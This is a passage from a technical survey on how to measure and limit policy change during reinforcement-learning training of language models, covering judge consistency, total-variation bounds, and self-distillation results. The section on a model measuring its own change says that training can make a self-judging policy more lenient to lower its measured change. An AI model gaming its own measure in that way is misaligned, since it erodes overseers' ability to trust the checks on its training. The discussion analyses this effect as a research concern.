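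Their results also show how much a model's behavior can depend on the format of the prompt. When they reversed the order of the fields in the page descriptions given to a trained model, its preferred action changed in 52% of situations and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, although the best action in every situation was unchanged. Presenting the menu of actions as a list changed 9.2% of its choices, and its success rate was 86.0%. Two policies could therefore look identical to a judge on one page layout and behave quite differently on another.

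### How reliable model judges are

Research on the consistency of model judges mostly concerns whether a judge that prefers answer A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Judging whether two answers are the same is a different task, but this research is the closest evidence available.

*ELSPR* (2025) reports that even GPT-4 gives circular preferences often enough to undermine its verdicts, and that an earlier attempt to fix this with six different prompts helped little. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that circular preferences generally became more common as the compared models got closer in performance. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo throughout. Successive versions of a policy are about as close as two models can be, so a judge is probably least reliable when used to limit the size of a single step.

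*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found a stronger judge more consistent than a weaker one. Asking judges to reason step by step before ranking two answers made their preferences more accurate but also more often circular. Giving each answer its own score and averaging avoids circular preferences, because numbers always have an order. But these scores don't help measure change, since two entirely different answers can get the same score.

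A judge can also compare two policies directly. Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare transcripts from their agents with transcripts from untrained Mixtral.

| Agent's KL budget | Mixtral's transcript "better" | Mixtral's transcript "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |

These percentages give a lower bound on total variation. When a judge sees one transcript from each policy, in random order, the best possible rate of picking the right one is 1 − (1 − D_TV)²/2. A rate of 96% therefore requires a total variation of at least 0.72. For the 10-nat agent, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.45 when the judge is asked about quality, but only 0.24 when it is asked about complexity. The measured distance depends on the question, so a low value may mean only that the judge was asked the wrong one.

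Sampling error is a greater problem when limiting single steps. To detect a rise in an answer's share from 50% to 51%, a developer would need about 20,000 judged replies from each policy, whereas the models' own probabilities show the change exactly. Judging also takes a lot of computation. Comparing every pair among 20 old and 20 new replies, with entailment checked in both directions, takes 1,560 judgements for one prompt, while KL needs one pass of the reference model over each new reply. Comparing each reply with only one member of each existing group would take fewer judgements, but the result could depend on the order of the replies.

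### When a model measures its own change

If the policy being trained also acts as the judge, training can lower the measured change by making the judge more lenient. A frozen copy cannot become more lenient, but it starts with the same blind spots. If a model tends to confuse two drug names, it may write the wrong one and then, as judge, accept it as the same as the right one.

A common compromise is to use a running average of the policy's recent weights as the reference. If each update keeps 99% of the old average and the weights move steadily in one direction, the average settles about 99 steps behind the policy. The distance between the two then stops growing, no matter how far the policy has moved since training began, so this reference limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it drifts in total.

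A language model can also judge similarity as a compressor. Measuring a new policy's replies in the old policy's code only gives KL again, but the comparison becomes more informative if the model first reads another text. The number of nats this saves in encoding a reply y,

$$i(y;y')=\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid y')}{\pi_0(y)}$$

is high when the model regards y as similar to the text y′ that it has read.

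On-policy self-distillation builds this quantity into training. One model acts as both student and teacher, and the teacher sees a correct answer before it scores the student's attempt. Training then reduces the KL between the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each token. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive the best policy for a version with a frozen teacher and a KL penalty of strength β towards the base model:

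$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[i(y;y')\big]\Big)$$

The model's own measure of similarity replaces the reward. Suppose the base model gives one correct proof two-thirds of the time and a second correct proof one-third of the time, and the examples come in the same proportions. If seeing the first proof raises its probability to 0.9, and seeing the second raises its probability to 0.8, the best policy with β = 0 gives the first proof 73% of the time. Ordinary KL-penalised training with equal rewards would keep it at 67%. With β = 1, the penalty reduces the shift but doesn't remove it, and the policy gives the first proof 70% of the time.

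The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO on science questions. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of one attempt, and pass@16 is the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

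Self-distillation made a single attempt at least as accurate, but further attempts helped less because the attempts were more alike. In a toy problem with two equally good regions, self-distillation collapsed onto one region at every strength of KL penalty to the base policy, while GRPO kept both with any penalty above zero. In a graph path-finding task, giving the teacher varied examples from other models did not restore diversity.

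The usual token-level statistics did not reveal the problem. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models, which would normally suggest more varied output. On the graph task, token entropy did not distinguish ordinary GRPO from a version whose solutions were much more diverse, but counting the different routes in the answers did.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about distance measures, because the teacher in self-distillation is a target to move towards rather than a limit on how far the model moves. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO rather than with distillation from a separate teacher, so the results do not show how much of the loss comes from using the same model as teacher and student. They do show that a model's own judgement of similarity can favour what it already does most, and that a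 KL penalty to the base model does not necessarily correct this.

### Whether anyone penalises a judge's distance

No published method appears to use a model judge's verdicts about sameness as the update penalty itself. Among the closest methods, Laidlaw and colleagues use a learned classifier in their penalty, but it compares situations and actions without judging what they mean. Na and colleagues penalise a distance based on meaning, but they take it from a fixed table of embeddings. Mu and colleagues define a KL penalty over groups of outputs, but they use a program to do the grouping.

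Researchers use models' judgements of meaning elsewhere in training, mostly to encourage variety. Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite a method that sorts a model's replies into clusters and multiplies each reward by a diversity score. *SD-E$^2$* (2026) rewards semantic exploration but keeps an ordinary KL penalty on every token. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) limits change with a KL penalty on selected tokens. Ma and colleagues take their reward entirely from a classifier but still penalise KL divergence from a frozen reference model.

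Recent work on limiting single steps also relies on probabilities. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) does not use the old policy's probabilities. It shows that a fixed change in a reply's probability shifts KL most when that probability is close to 0 or 1, so it drops replies whose average log-likelihood under the current policy is extreme. Training was about as stable as with GRPO, whereas GRPO collapsed when the researchers fixed its probability ratio at 1. The method needs no judge or second model, but it does not measure how far the policy has moved.
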